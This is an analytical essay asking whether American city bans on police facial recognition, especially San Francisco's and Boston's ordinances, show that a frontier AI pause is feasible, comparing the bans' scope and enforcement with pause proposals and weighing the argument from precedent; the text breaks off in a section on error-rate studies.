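# Do Facial Recognition Bans Show That a Frontier AI Pause Is Feasible?

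## What the bans forbade and what a frontier pause would forbid

Facial recognition is software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to confirm or discover who someone is. American police forces adopted it over the 2000s and 2010s, mostly without statutes addressing it. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to forbid its own police and other departments to use it, and Boston and several smaller places soon did the same. Most of these laws are bans, meaning they have no end date. A few are moratoriums, which stop an activity for a set time or until some condition is met.

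The bans also bear on the dispute over whether a frontier AI pause is feasible. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build with very large computing resources. Some researchers and campaigners want a frontier pause, a deliberate halt to developing models more capable than those that exist, for a set time or until developers meet safety conditions. Many people doubt that any society could hold back such a useful technology, and supporters of a pause can answer by pointing to cities that held back facial recognition. How much the example proves depends on what the city councils banned and what a pause would forbid. The laws and the pause proposals are both more specific than the words "ban" and "pause" suggest.

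### How police facial recognition works

Facial recognition software first locates a face in a photograph or video frame, then turns and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network, which is a program trained on examples, converts the face into a template, a list of often several hundred numbers. The examples are photographs labelled by identity, and training adjusts the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. Only the similarity between lists matters, and no single number represents a feature such as nose length or eye colour. A common measure of similarity treats two lists as arrows *a* and *b* in a space of many dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way.

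To unlock, a phone compares the face at the screen with only the owner's stored template, while a police search compares one face with every face in a database. Fortune (2019), drawing on a 2016 study from Georgetown Law, reported that databases open to law enforcement already held one in every two Americans. The program scores each comparison and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. Unless the operator sets a high minimum score, the list has a top entry even when the person in the picture isn't in the database. An investigator therefore has to treat a match as a lead to check, not as an identification.

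In retrospective use, an investigator searches a database with a saved image after an event, such as a still from a shop's camera. In live use, cameras scan faces as people pass, and the software compares each one with a watchlist and alerts officers within seconds. The matching is the same, but errors matter more in live use because nearly everyone who walks past is of no interest to the police. Suppose that 50,000 people pass a camera, ten of them on the watchlist, and that the system catches eight of the ten while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the rest. Officers receive 58 alerts, of which 50 are wrong. Early British deployments produced similar ratios. *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites 2,297 false matches out of 2,470 for South Wales Police, and 8 correct matches out of 42 for London's Metropolitan Police. Newer software makes errors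 much less often, but people the police are not looking for still far outnumber those they are.

### The San Francisco ordinance

Accounts of the vote by San Francisco's eleven-member Board of Supervisors differ. Zeng and colleagues call it unanimous, while press reports usually give 8 to 1. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2019) show that 8 to 1 was the vote at the first of two readings, on May 14, when Catherine Stefani dissented and two supervisors were absent with leave. On May 21 the Board gave the ordinance final passage by 10 to 1, with Stefani again dissenting. That day the sponsor, Aaron Peskin, had the file duplicated to correct a detail about who may extend a deadline. The corrected copy passed on June 4, also by 10 to 1, and became law without the mayor's signature. The unanimous votes in the record were on amendments and routine business.

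The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) mostly covers technologies other than facial recognition, such as licence plate readers, gunshot detectors, body cameras and devices that imitate mobile phone masts. A department that wants any of these tools must write an impact report, take a draft policy through a public hearing, and win the Board's approval, which requires that the benefits outweigh the costs.

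Departments cannot make such an application for facial recognition. Section 19B.2(d) makes it unlawful for any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" either the technology or any information that comes from it. The definition covers any "automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual" from the face, so the ban applies to both live and retrospective use. The ban on information matters as much as the ban on the technology, because without it a San Francisco detective could have sent a photograph to a neighbouring force and asked for a name.

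The rule binds only the city's officials, departments, boards and commissions. It does not cover private companies, state police, federal agencies, or the federally regulated facilities at the city's own airport and port. The District Attorney and the Sheriff can claim an exemption for investigations and prosecutions by certifying in writing to the city's Controller that they need a particular technology. They must also either explain how the ordinance would obstruct their work or declare that giving the explanation would obstruct it. The Police Department has no such exemption. A department that accidentally receives a facial recognition result does not breach the rule if it did not ask for the result and logs the event in an annual report.

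The ordinance also has an emergency clause that lets departments use unapproved surveillance technology for up to seven days when someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. On the natural reading, this clause does not cover facial recognition, because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter.

Anyone may enforce the ordinance by suing the City for an order to stop or correct a violation, after giving the City written notice and 30 days to fix it. A plaintiff who wins recovers legal fees. The ordinance carries no criminal penalty, because the Board removed a clause in an earlier draft that made knowing misuse of surveillance technology a misdemeanour. Seven months later, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019) loosened the rule on possession so that departments could keep devices with built-in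 face recognition as long as they did not use that feature.

### The Boston ordinance

Boston's council voted unanimously on June 24, 2020, to send its measure to the mayor, a majority large enough to override a veto (Connecticut Public, 2020). The ordinance, included in full in Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020), uses the term "face surveillance" and defines it more broadly than San Francisco had defined face recognition. The term also covers software for "capturing information about an individual" from the face. A program that guesses the age or mood of passers-by would seem to fall under it even if it never identifies anyone.

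The Boston rule also covers more people. It binds every city department and any person or entity acting on the city's behalf, including contractors and vendors. They may not obtain, retain, possess, access or use a face surveillance system or information derived from one, and the city may not make an agreement with a third party to get either. As printed, a further clause on permits covers only third parties acting on Boston's behalf, although the committee's chair, Lydia Edwards, described it as extending the ban to private surveillance under a government permit. The rule does not cover a shop or stadium that scans its own customers for its own purposes.

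The Boston exemption that matters most for policing lets officials investigating a specific crime use evidence that a face surveillance system may have generated. The committee added the condition that neither Boston nor any Boston official produced or requested the evidence. Boston police can therefore act on a match that another agency sends unprompted. San Francisco's text is stricter and excuses only inadvertent or unintentional receipt and use. Boston's other exemptions cover face unlock on officials' phones, phones seized as evidence, ordinary social media, software that blurs faces but cannot recognise them, and compliance with a federal law on missing children.

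Boston's remedies go somewhat further than San Francisco's. Officials must delete data gathered in breach of the ordinance as soon as they discover it, and no city body may receive it in evidence. That exclusion applies only to the city's own proceedings, not to criminal trials, which take place in state courts. Any person may sue without a waiting period, and a winning plaintiff recovers legal fees. A city employee who breaks the rule may face retraining, suspension or dismissal, subject to due process and union agreements, but as in San Francisco, there is no criminal penalty.

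### Other bans in the United States

Five other Massachusetts communities had passed similar bans before Boston, according to the Associated Press: Cambridge, Springfield, Northampton, Brookline and Somerville. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) surveyed such bans in several countries and found that they differ a good deal, with most of its examples coming from American cities. Some cover only what a city itself acquires and uses. Others also bar the city from using a third party's results, and some specify whether donated software counts as well as purchased software.

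| Place | Year | Whom the rule binds |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, California | 2019 | City departments, with a way out for the District Attorney and Sheriff |
| Somerville, Massachusetts | 2019 | City government |
| Oakland, California | 2019 | City government |
| Berkeley, California | 2019 | City government |
| Brookline, Cambridge, Northampton and Springfield, Massachusetts | By June 2020 | Municipal government |
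| Boston, Massachusetts | 2020 | City departments and anyone acting for them |
| Portland, Oregon | 2020 | City bureaus; under a separate ordinance, private businesses in places open to the public |
| California (moratorium) | 2020 to 2022 | State and local police, for body cameras only |

Some states restrict facial recognition without banning it. Rutgers' *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) cites Washington and Colorado, which let agencies deploy it once they meet requirements on testing, reporting and oversight. These laws set conditions on use, so they do not belong in a list of bans. Several of the bans in the table have changed since they passed.

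### What a frontier pause would stop

No government has enacted a frontier pause, so any account of what one would forbid has to rely on proposals. These differ on what should stop, who should stop, for how long, and what would allow work to resume.

Most of the detailed proposals would restrict training, the stage at which a company runs enormous quantities of data through a model on thousands of specialised chips until the model performs well. Training can be measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes (floating-point operations, or FLOP), so a law can cap it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this mechanism a "Compute Pause Button". A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ operations. By outside estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI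 released in 2023, took about twenty times as many. The treaty would therefore be stricter than a freeze at today's frontier, because it would forbid developers to repeat training runs they completed years ago. It envisages sanctions and visa bans against states that pressed ahead regardless and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

A ceiling on computing alone does not stop capabilities from improving, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore treats limits on research as one of two pillars of a halt, alongside controls on chips, but leaves open which research the limits should cover. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the full set of measures: a ceiling on training, chip monitoring, restrictions on research into general capabilities and into training spread across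 many sites, and inspections between states so that each can check that its rivals comply. If catastrophically dangerous models already existed, governments would also have to monitor inference, the running of finished models.

Other proposals would still let companies train new models. A halt on release would keep a new model from the public, but its developer could still use it internally and build the next one. Capabilities would keep rising out of public view, so a halt on release alone is not a frontier pause. A halt on automated research would stop companies from using a finished model to develop its successor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). This delay is closer to pacing, which slows the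 growth of frontier capabilities without halting it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction, whether one country or many.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes restraint by a single actor from restraint by several. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to work on safety until they catch up, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. It needs nobody's consent to do either. Coordinated restraint requires either national regulation of all the companies in a country or an agreement between countries. One can follow the other. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part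 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly as a signal to China, with negotiations for an international slowdown to follow. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, as slowly as the United States could go without losing.

Proposed durations run from Amodei's 60 days to many years. To assess the upper end, Carlsmith supposes that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would end ordinary death and the other threats to human survival. Each year of delay would then allow deaths and risks that it could have prevented. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent. On these figures, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers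 the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with human interests, by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation assumes that the world can start and stop a pause at will, which Carlsmith concedes is far from reality.

The calculation also affects what should end a pause, since a halt that lasts until there is formal proof of safety may continue to have these drawbacks long after the gains have dwindled. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once developers have shown them to be safe enough. A regime that only red-lights is easier to design, but it leaves open how the halt would end, which could become an urgent question if the halt started to fail. Green-lighting needs a body that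 can judge a model's safety, and such a body may be hard to set up among several countries unless they share algorithms and other secrets. Carlsmith still favours including green-lighting, together with room for safety research while the restraint lasts. The result would resemble a standing set of requirements that developers must meet again at each new level of capability, rather than one long pause.

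San Francisco's ordinance contains both patterns. It bans city departments from using facial recognition and sets an approval procedure for their use of other surveillance technology, such as licence plate readers. Neither rule restricts what companies may build. The table compares a city ban with a frontier pause on the points covered so far.

| | City ban on facial recognition | Frontier pause, as proposed |
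|---|---|---|
| What stops | Acquisition and use of the software, and use of its results | Training above a set scale and research that raises capabilities; in narrower versions, the use of new models in AI research |
| Who must comply | The city's own departments and, in Boston, those acting for them | AI developers: one company, all those in one country, or all those in the countries that sign an agreement |
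| What stays lawful | Making and selling the software; state, federal and most private use; some unrequested results | Training below the ceiling; use of existing models, possibly under monitoring; safety research in most versions |
| Enforcement | Civil suits by any person; in Boston also deletion of data, exclusion of evidence and staff discipline | Monitoring of chips, inspection between states, sanctions, and disruption of forbidden projects |
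| Duration | No end date | From about two months to many years, or open-ended |
| What ends it | A new law | A fixed date, approval of the next step as safe, or the failure of an agreement |

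## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument from precedent, which runs from the city bans to a frontier pause, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some societies refused police facial recognition, an AI technology that worked and that people wanted.
2. They refused it by choice, and not because demand was lacking.
3. The refusal held.
4. A frontier pause resembles the bans in the respects that matter.
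5. Therefore, a frontier pause is feasible.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several people have defended parts of it, mostly before today's frontier models existed, but it is hard to find anyone who argues all the way from city bans to a frontier pause.

### Who argues for which part

*Bring on the Technology Bans* (Toyama, 2019) comes closest. Kentaro Toyama, who studies the social effects of digital technology at the University of Michigan, wrote it a month after Oakland became the third American city to ban facial recognition. Toyama wanted legislators to consider bans and moratoriums, not necessarily permanent or absolute, on other emerging technologies, especially those that use AI. Toyama argues that most new digital products meet no pressing need, that innovators always underestimate the harm their products will do, and that technology companies can keep lobbying until activists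 run out of energy. A ban, in Toyama's view, would require companies to win legal and social permission before releasing a product.

That is a case for wanting more bans, but Toyama is more pessimistic about whether they would work. Nuclear weapons take large resources to build and test, which makes them easier to contain, whereas software is easy to share. China, Russia and North Korea have used hacking techniques from the US National Security Agency in their attacks. Like a nuclear weapon, a frontier AI model takes large resources to build, in this case thousands of specialised chips, but the finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Toyama's worry therefore applies more to recalling a finished model than to stopping the next training run.

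Evan Greer, director of the campaign group Fight for the Future, made a comparison that supports the fourth premise. In September 2021, the United Nations human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI that endangers human rights, including state use of facial recognition. In response, Greer likened facial recognition to nuclear and biological weapons, as a technology so harmful that it "cannot be effectively regulated, it must be banned" (Thorbecke, 2021, *Citing human rights risks, UN calls for ban on certain AI tech*). Campaigners for a frontier pause reason about superintelligence in much the same way. But Greer was concerned about a threat to human liberty, not human survival, and one technology can be harder to stop than another that is equally dangerous.

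Pause campaigners mostly cite other precedents. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* lists the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, several weapons treaties and the UN declaration on human cloning. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people signed in 2025, also cites treaties, although it includes mass surveillance among the uses of AI that states might prohibit. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites American rules on uranium enrichment, new drugs, housing and hairdressing. None of the three mentions the facial recognition bans. *Is Pausing AI Possible?* relies on European opposition to genetically modified food and on Germany's exit from nuclear power, under a heading that describes the match as only "kinda" there.

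Their choice makes sense if a pause needs several countries, since a city ordinance, unlike a treaty, doesn't bind countries. Of these cases, human cloning is the most similar to the facial recognition bans. According to PauseAI, about 60 countries have banned human cloning fully or partly without a binding global agreement, and nobody has verified the birth of a human clone. These separate bans added up to nearly worldwide restraint, which has not happened with facial recognition.

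### Three things "feasible" can mean

The conclusion could mean that refusing AI is possible at all, and one case is enough to establish that. If San Francisco turned down a working AI technology that its police wanted, even for a year, then such refusals are possible, and a later repeal would not change that. But an existence proof of this kind does not show how often societies refuse a technology or under what conditions.

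A bolder reading is that a pause is more likely than sceptics think. This is a claim about how much sceptics should change their minds, so it depends on what they believed beforehand. It also requires that the bans be more likely if a pause is feasible than if it is not.

The boldest reading is that campaigners could win a pause now. Whether they could depends on present facts that we can't learn from a precedent in city policing, such as what the American and Chinese governments want and whether inspectors could detect secret training.

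Much of the disagreement over the bans comes from switching between two claims, that refusal is possible and that a pause is within reach. Supporters can prove the first and then write as though the second were true, while sceptics can point out that the bans don't put a pause within reach and then treat them as worthless. A false premise also doesn't make the conclusion false. If every ban had collapsed within a month, this argument would fail, but a frontier pause might still be feasible for other reasons.

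### Determinism and its critics

The claim that societies can refuse a technology at all is modest, but it matters because some people come close to denying it. Few writers hold the bluntest form of technological determinism, the view that people will build and adopt useful technologies whatever their societies decide. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a "technological completion conjecture", on which humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability, provided that science does not stop. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a mechanism for determinism, in which military and economic competition favours states that adopt powerful technologies over those that don't. He still grants that social groups have considerable freedom to steer technologies in the short run.

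Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, applies this thinking to AI in his book *The Coming Wave*. He writes that "proliferation is the default" for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions. The Ottoman Empire went without a printing press until 1727, Japan's shoguns shut out most of the world for almost three centuries, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but all three eventually had to adopt what they had kept out. Suleyman concludes that slowing down is not an option and instead proposes a safety research effort on the scale of the Apollo programme.

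Suleyman could accept that a city council banned facial recognition and still hold that nobody will refuse AI in general, so the city bans do not refute him. His own examples are stronger evidence against his view. Gutenberg was printing in the 1450s, so the Ottoman delay in adopting printing lasted over 250 years, and most proposed AI pauses are far shorter. If proliferation is inevitable only in the long run, a pause of several years remains possible. Old delays are weak evidence about what a country could manage today, when ideas cross borders in seconds. But past general-purpose technologies often came from scattered inventors, while a few companies train frontier models in large data centres that a regulator could find.

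Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues against determinism by listing valuable technologies that people have slowed or not pursued because of safety or ethical concerns. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work. Hardly anyone tries to clone or genetically alter humans, although countries might gain an edge by doing so and have not explicitly agreed to abstain.

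Grace adds that even technologies nobody opposes can go undeveloped for years. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace infers that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". Grace also suspects that people who worry about AI treat any pressure above zero as unlimited, and so see no value in a temporary delay.

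Some items on Grace's list are better evidence than others. Grace is guessing that they have substantial economic value, and governments slowed some of them, such as fracking and nuclear energy, in some places but not others. In the strep A case, a regulator held back a valuable vaccine for decades, but no country could have used it to dominate another. The list is good evidence that restraint is common, but weaker evidence that it survives intense competition.

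The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), explains why such cases are easy to overlook. Dangerous weapons that were planned but never built get much less attention than those that were. In England, inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. When people do remember an abandoned technology, they tend to assume that it could never have worked, because otherwise states would have raced to build it. As a result, they underestimate how often societies hold back.

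Maas's point is limited because the reasons for abandoning a technology are hard to untangle, as Maas partly concedes. A historian looking for restraint may count a programme that ended because of infighting or a budget cut, not because anyone judged it dangerous. The facial recognition bans, by contrast, were clearly decisions to refuse, because the councils voted in public on a written text.

In *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies*, written for the Alan Turing Institute, Leslie (2020) uses facial recognition itself to argue against technological determinism. Leslie objects to treating the technology as inevitable, partly because people who do so discuss how to fix its faults without asking whether anyone should use it. Leslie argues that its spread "is not inevitable at all", citing retreats by companies, moratoria by large technology firms, successful lawsuits and local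 bans. For Leslie, these events suggest that society can still control technological change. A report from the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a similar point about biometric surveillance the same year. Both came out when the oldest city ban was little more than a year old, too early to tell whether the bans, moratoria and retreats would last.

More recent critics apply the claim to AI as a whole but support it with other cases. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes the AI Resist List, a database of opposition to the industry. It includes a lawsuit over a data centre in New Mexico and a Japanese union's successful effort to make IBM disclose data behind its AI-assisted pay decisions. Molnar, who worked on the project, does not claim that resistance always succeeds. Like the city bans, most of these actions contest where companies build AI or how employers use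 it, rather than seeking to halt the development of more capable models.

Some of the firmest supporters of a facial recognition ban hold a soft form of determinism. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and the philosopher Evan Selinger describe their own outlook this way. They think that incentives, human nature and the actions a tool makes easy push societies in predictable directions, though they don't regard technology as unstoppable or the future as fixed. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues that a ban is the only appropriate response because current American law makes mass surveillance "nearly inevitable". In Hartzog's account, even harmless-looking uses get people accustomed to the technology and make it easier to introduce worse ones.

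Under soft determinism, if the pressure to adopt a technology continues after a ban passes, keeping the ban is much stronger evidence that restraint is feasible than passing it, which shows little. The theory also supports flat prohibitions over rules that permit some uses, because each permitted use adds to the pressure. For frontier AI, this is a reason to prefer a firm ceiling on training to looser forms of pacing, but not a reason to expect governments to adopt one.

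### Whether cities refused something that worked

The evidence that people wanted police facial recognition is fairly good. Mind Matters (2020) quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry-funded think tank, who called San Francisco's ban "a very extreme reaction". He wanted the technology used to find missing elderly people, fight sex trafficking and identify suspects after a terrorist attack. According to the American Bar Association's ABA Journal, communities that debate a new surveillance technology almost always adopt it, with some promise of oversight. Catherine Crump, who directs a technology law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that she had never before seen communities put a moratorium on one.

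Rutgers' survey includes a contrasting case in which demand was lacking. Chicago ended its Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of involvement in violence, after evaluators found limited evidence that it reduced crime, so the city gave up little. Facial recognition had more enthusiastic defenders, though how much a city gave up by banning it depends on how much its police had been using it.

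Whether the technology "worked" is less clear, because some of the people who banned it said that it didn't. When Anchorage, Alaska, voted for a near-total ban on government use in 2023, Assembly member Joey Sweet said that "Facial recognition technology doesn't work" and also objected that it infringed on privacy, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. A 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Thorbecke cites, did find that most facial recognition software on the market produced more false matches for Asian and Black faces than for white ones.

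As facial recognition becomes more accurate, the objection that it misidentifies people weakens, while the objection that it could let the state follow everyone grows stronger, because accuracy makes tracking easier. Supporters of a frontier pause fear systems that are too capable, so their case resembles the surveillance objection. A vote to ban faulty software is therefore a poor precedent for refusing powerful software. San Francisco's ban rested on both grounds, as Rutgers notes, and nobody can say for certain whether it would have passed on surveillance concerns alone.

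The word "societies" in the first premise is also too broad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, counted at least 16 more municipalities that followed San Francisco within three years. The United States has about 19,500 municipal governments, so fewer than one in a thousand had acted. These cases are enough to show that such bans are possible, but they represent a few unusual councils better than a society.

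Biometric Update reported in 2023 that some American legislatures had weakened their facial recognition bans soon after passing them. A short-lived ban still shows that refusal is possible. But a frontier pause would have to meet a stricter standard, because a single forbidden training run could produce the model that the pause was meant to prevent.

### Two tests of a good analogue

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which concerns resemblance. Any two cases are alike in some way, so the argument needs a rule for deciding which similarities matter. Research on protests against new technologies suggests two tests. The first is whether similar forces drive the development of the technologies, because restraint has to overcome those forces. The second is whether people have similar motives for restraining them, because those motives create the counter-pressure. Neither test concerns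 how a technology works internally, so by these tests the bans are not a stronger precedent just because facial recognition and frontier models both run on neural networks and are both called "AI".

Facial recognition is a poor match for frontier AI in what drives its adoption. Police departments wanted quicker identifications and vendors wanted sales, but a council that banned the technology was mainly restricting its own staff, and no vendor's future depended on San Francisco. Frontier AI is driven by companies that invest many billions of dollars and by governments that see the technology as a source of national power. Joanna Redden and colleagues counted 61 automated decision systems, a category that includes facial recognition, that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020. Governments often adopt such systems mainly for administrative efficiency, which officials can forgo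 without asking an industry to stop.

Castro opposed both kinds of restraint, but on different grounds. Castro's case against San Francisco's ban concerned what local police would lose. Later, in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023), Castro opposed a halt to frontier training, arguing in part that it would allow China to gain an advantage. In the same article, the computer scientist Andrew Ng said there was no realistic way to stop every team from scaling up its models "unless governments step in". Ng did not want them to, but his remark leaves open that governments could impose a pause.

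The match is better on motives. Some opponents of facial recognition were reacting to harms that had already happened, such as the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Michigan, but they also feared a future in which nobody could walk down a street unidentified. The UN report behind Bachelet's appeal called for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public places until authorities could show that the systems met privacy standards and were free of serious accuracy problems and discrimination. Pause campaigners ask AI developers for a similar conditional pause. Their task is harder in one respect, because the catastrophe they fear has not happened and they have no victims to point to.

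Two other cases show that a precedent can pass one test and fail another. In the late 1990s, European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops. In 2021, a Harvard team postponed a test flight in Sweden for an experiment on reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere, after environmental groups and the Indigenous Saami Council objected.

| Case | What drove the technology | What motivated restraint | Match with a frontier pause |
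|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition in American cities | Police convenience and vendors' sales | Wrongful arrests, bias and fear of mass surveillance | Poor on drivers, partial on motives |
| Genetically modified food in Europe | Large companies expecting high profits | Distrust of companies and regulators, a sense of injustice | Closer on drivers, partial on motives |
| Outdoor tests of solar geoengineering | University research with modest budgets | Fear of uncertain, possibly catastrophic effects | Poor on drivers, close on motives |

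By these tests, genetically modified food is a better precedent than facial recognition. Biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Monsanto paid $5 million for a single advertising campaign in Europe, where the industry still lost. No disaster involving the crops had occurred, but *Is Pausing AI Possible?* points to other scandals of the period, such as mad cow disease, which had damaged trust in governments' handling of biological risks. This restraint was regional too, since farmers elsewhere kept planting the crops.

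Maas adds that it helped states and companies hold back unilaterally in the past when the technology needed long and uncertain development with no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Frontier AI largely lacks these advantages, since several companies compete and each sells one model while training the next. Police facial recognition also lacked the first two, since many vendors already sold it, and public dislike was the main reason for the bans. Dislike was enough because the councils only had to stop their own departments from using a product.

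Some officials who could accept a ban of that sort would oppose a wider one. Canada's privacy commissioner said in testimony (openparliament.ca, 2019) that a ban or moratorium was more likely to make sense for specific uses than for facial recognition as a whole, because the technology might serve useful public purposes, including in law enforcement. Someone with that view could support every city ban in the United States and still oppose a frontier pause.

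### How far the bans should move a sceptic

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say what "likelier than sceptics think" would require. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a frontier pause is feasible, and the evidence is that some cities banned police facial recognition.

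Suppose, purely for illustration, that a sceptic gives a pause a 10 per cent chance of being feasible, or odds of 1 to 9. If the bans were 1.1 times as likely if a pause is feasible as if it is not, the odds become 1.1 to 9 and the probability rises to about 11 per cent. If they were 3 times as likely, the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability rises to 25 per cent. The sceptic would hardly notice the first change, but the second might alter how much effort a government puts into preparing for a pause.

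The right ratio depends mainly on how likely the bans would have been if a frontier pause were out of reach. If pauses fail because rival states cannot trust each other, Somerville's council could still have banned facial recognition, since it needed no foreign state's cooperation. The bans would then be about as likely whether or not a pause was feasible, and the ratio would be close to 1. If pauses instead fail because elected officials never turn down a useful technology once experts and companies recommend it, the bans would have been surprising, and the ratio would be well above 1. So how much the bans should count depends on why a sceptic thinks a pause would fail.

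Crump's surprise at the early votes doesn't show that the likelihood ratio is high, because an event can be surprising on both hypotheses. If the bans had a 3 per cent chance on one hypothesis and a 2.7 per cent chance on the other, the ratio would be only about 1.1. The number of cities also matters. If each of 19,500 municipalities had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a ban, we would expect about 20 bans, and the chance of none would be less than one in a hundred million. Learning that at least one city passed a ban is therefore weak evidence about anything much larger than a city.

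The seventeenth ban added far less evidence than the first, because the later councils followed San Francisco's lead and heard similar arguments. Treating all seventeen as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each, would therefore overstate their weight. The combined ratio would be about 5, which would lift the sceptic from 10 per cent to 36 per cent. A fair count would also include the many communities that debated surveillance technology and bought it. And a sceptic who has already taken account of vaccines, cloning and the other cases on Grace's list learns less from the bans than one who believed that nobody ever refuses a technology.

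The poor match on drivers suggests a ratio nearer to 1.1 than to 3 for a sceptic who mainly worries about commercial pressure or foreign rivals. The bans should surprise a strict determinist more. They should lead that person to give up determinism, but there are plenty of other reasons to doubt that a pause is feasible.

### Whether campaigners could win a pause now

*The Closing Window* defines the option to restrain AI as a conditional ability: if major governments came to see further frontier development as an unacceptable risk, they would still be able to restrict it enough. A pause can be feasible in this sense even if no government intends to start one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a detailed halt but concedes that, when it appeared in November 2025, the United States and China were not worried enough to agree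 to one.

The American public seems more willing. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reported a poll in which 64 per cent said that developers should not create superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. *Is Pausing AI Possible?* cites earlier surveys that found between 51 and 61 per cent in favour of some form of pause. But people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and in one of these surveys only 4 per cent named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. The city bans can't show whether this support would survive a serious campaign against it.

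Precedents can still affect what people are willing to try. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses Zaidi and Dafoe's work on the radical plans for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War. Those plans failed, but they widened the range of measures that people can now imagine for AI. An enacted facial recognition ban might do the same for a legislator who has only heard that technology cannot be stopped. This political effect could be large even if the ban is weak evidence that an AI pause is feasible.

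Yudkowsky and Soares think the real obstacle is belief. They write on If Anyone Builds It that humanity is quite able to impede technologies and that people do not understand the threat from superintelligence. Grace argues that if people know a machine would probably destroy them along with everyone else, they have no economic reason to build it, and restraint would need much less enforcement. Both arguments assume that the people in charge can be convinced in time. The facial recognition bans are better evidence about that than about the force of global competition, because campaigners persuaded officials to give up a tool their own police departments could have used.

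## How the bans were won, and whether frontier AI offers the same conditions

Campaigners had several advantages when they asked councils to stop using facial recognition. Researchers had published error rates that anyone could understand, a national organisation had a model law ready, and councils could restrict their own police without anyone else's consent. In the summer of 2020, protests against police violence added pressure. If the bans depended on these conditions, the prospects for a frontier AI pause depend partly on whether frontier AI offers them too. Some of the best-known evidence against facial recognition appeared after the first bans, so the dates help show which conditions mattered.

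### Error rates and wrongful arrests

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Face++. They collected 1,270 photographs of legislators from three African and three European countries, graded each face by skin tone, and had the programs classify each person as male or female. Each program misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's program misclassified 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women, and the other two misclassified more than a third. The historian Edward Higgs, writing in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), attributes such failures to training on white faces.

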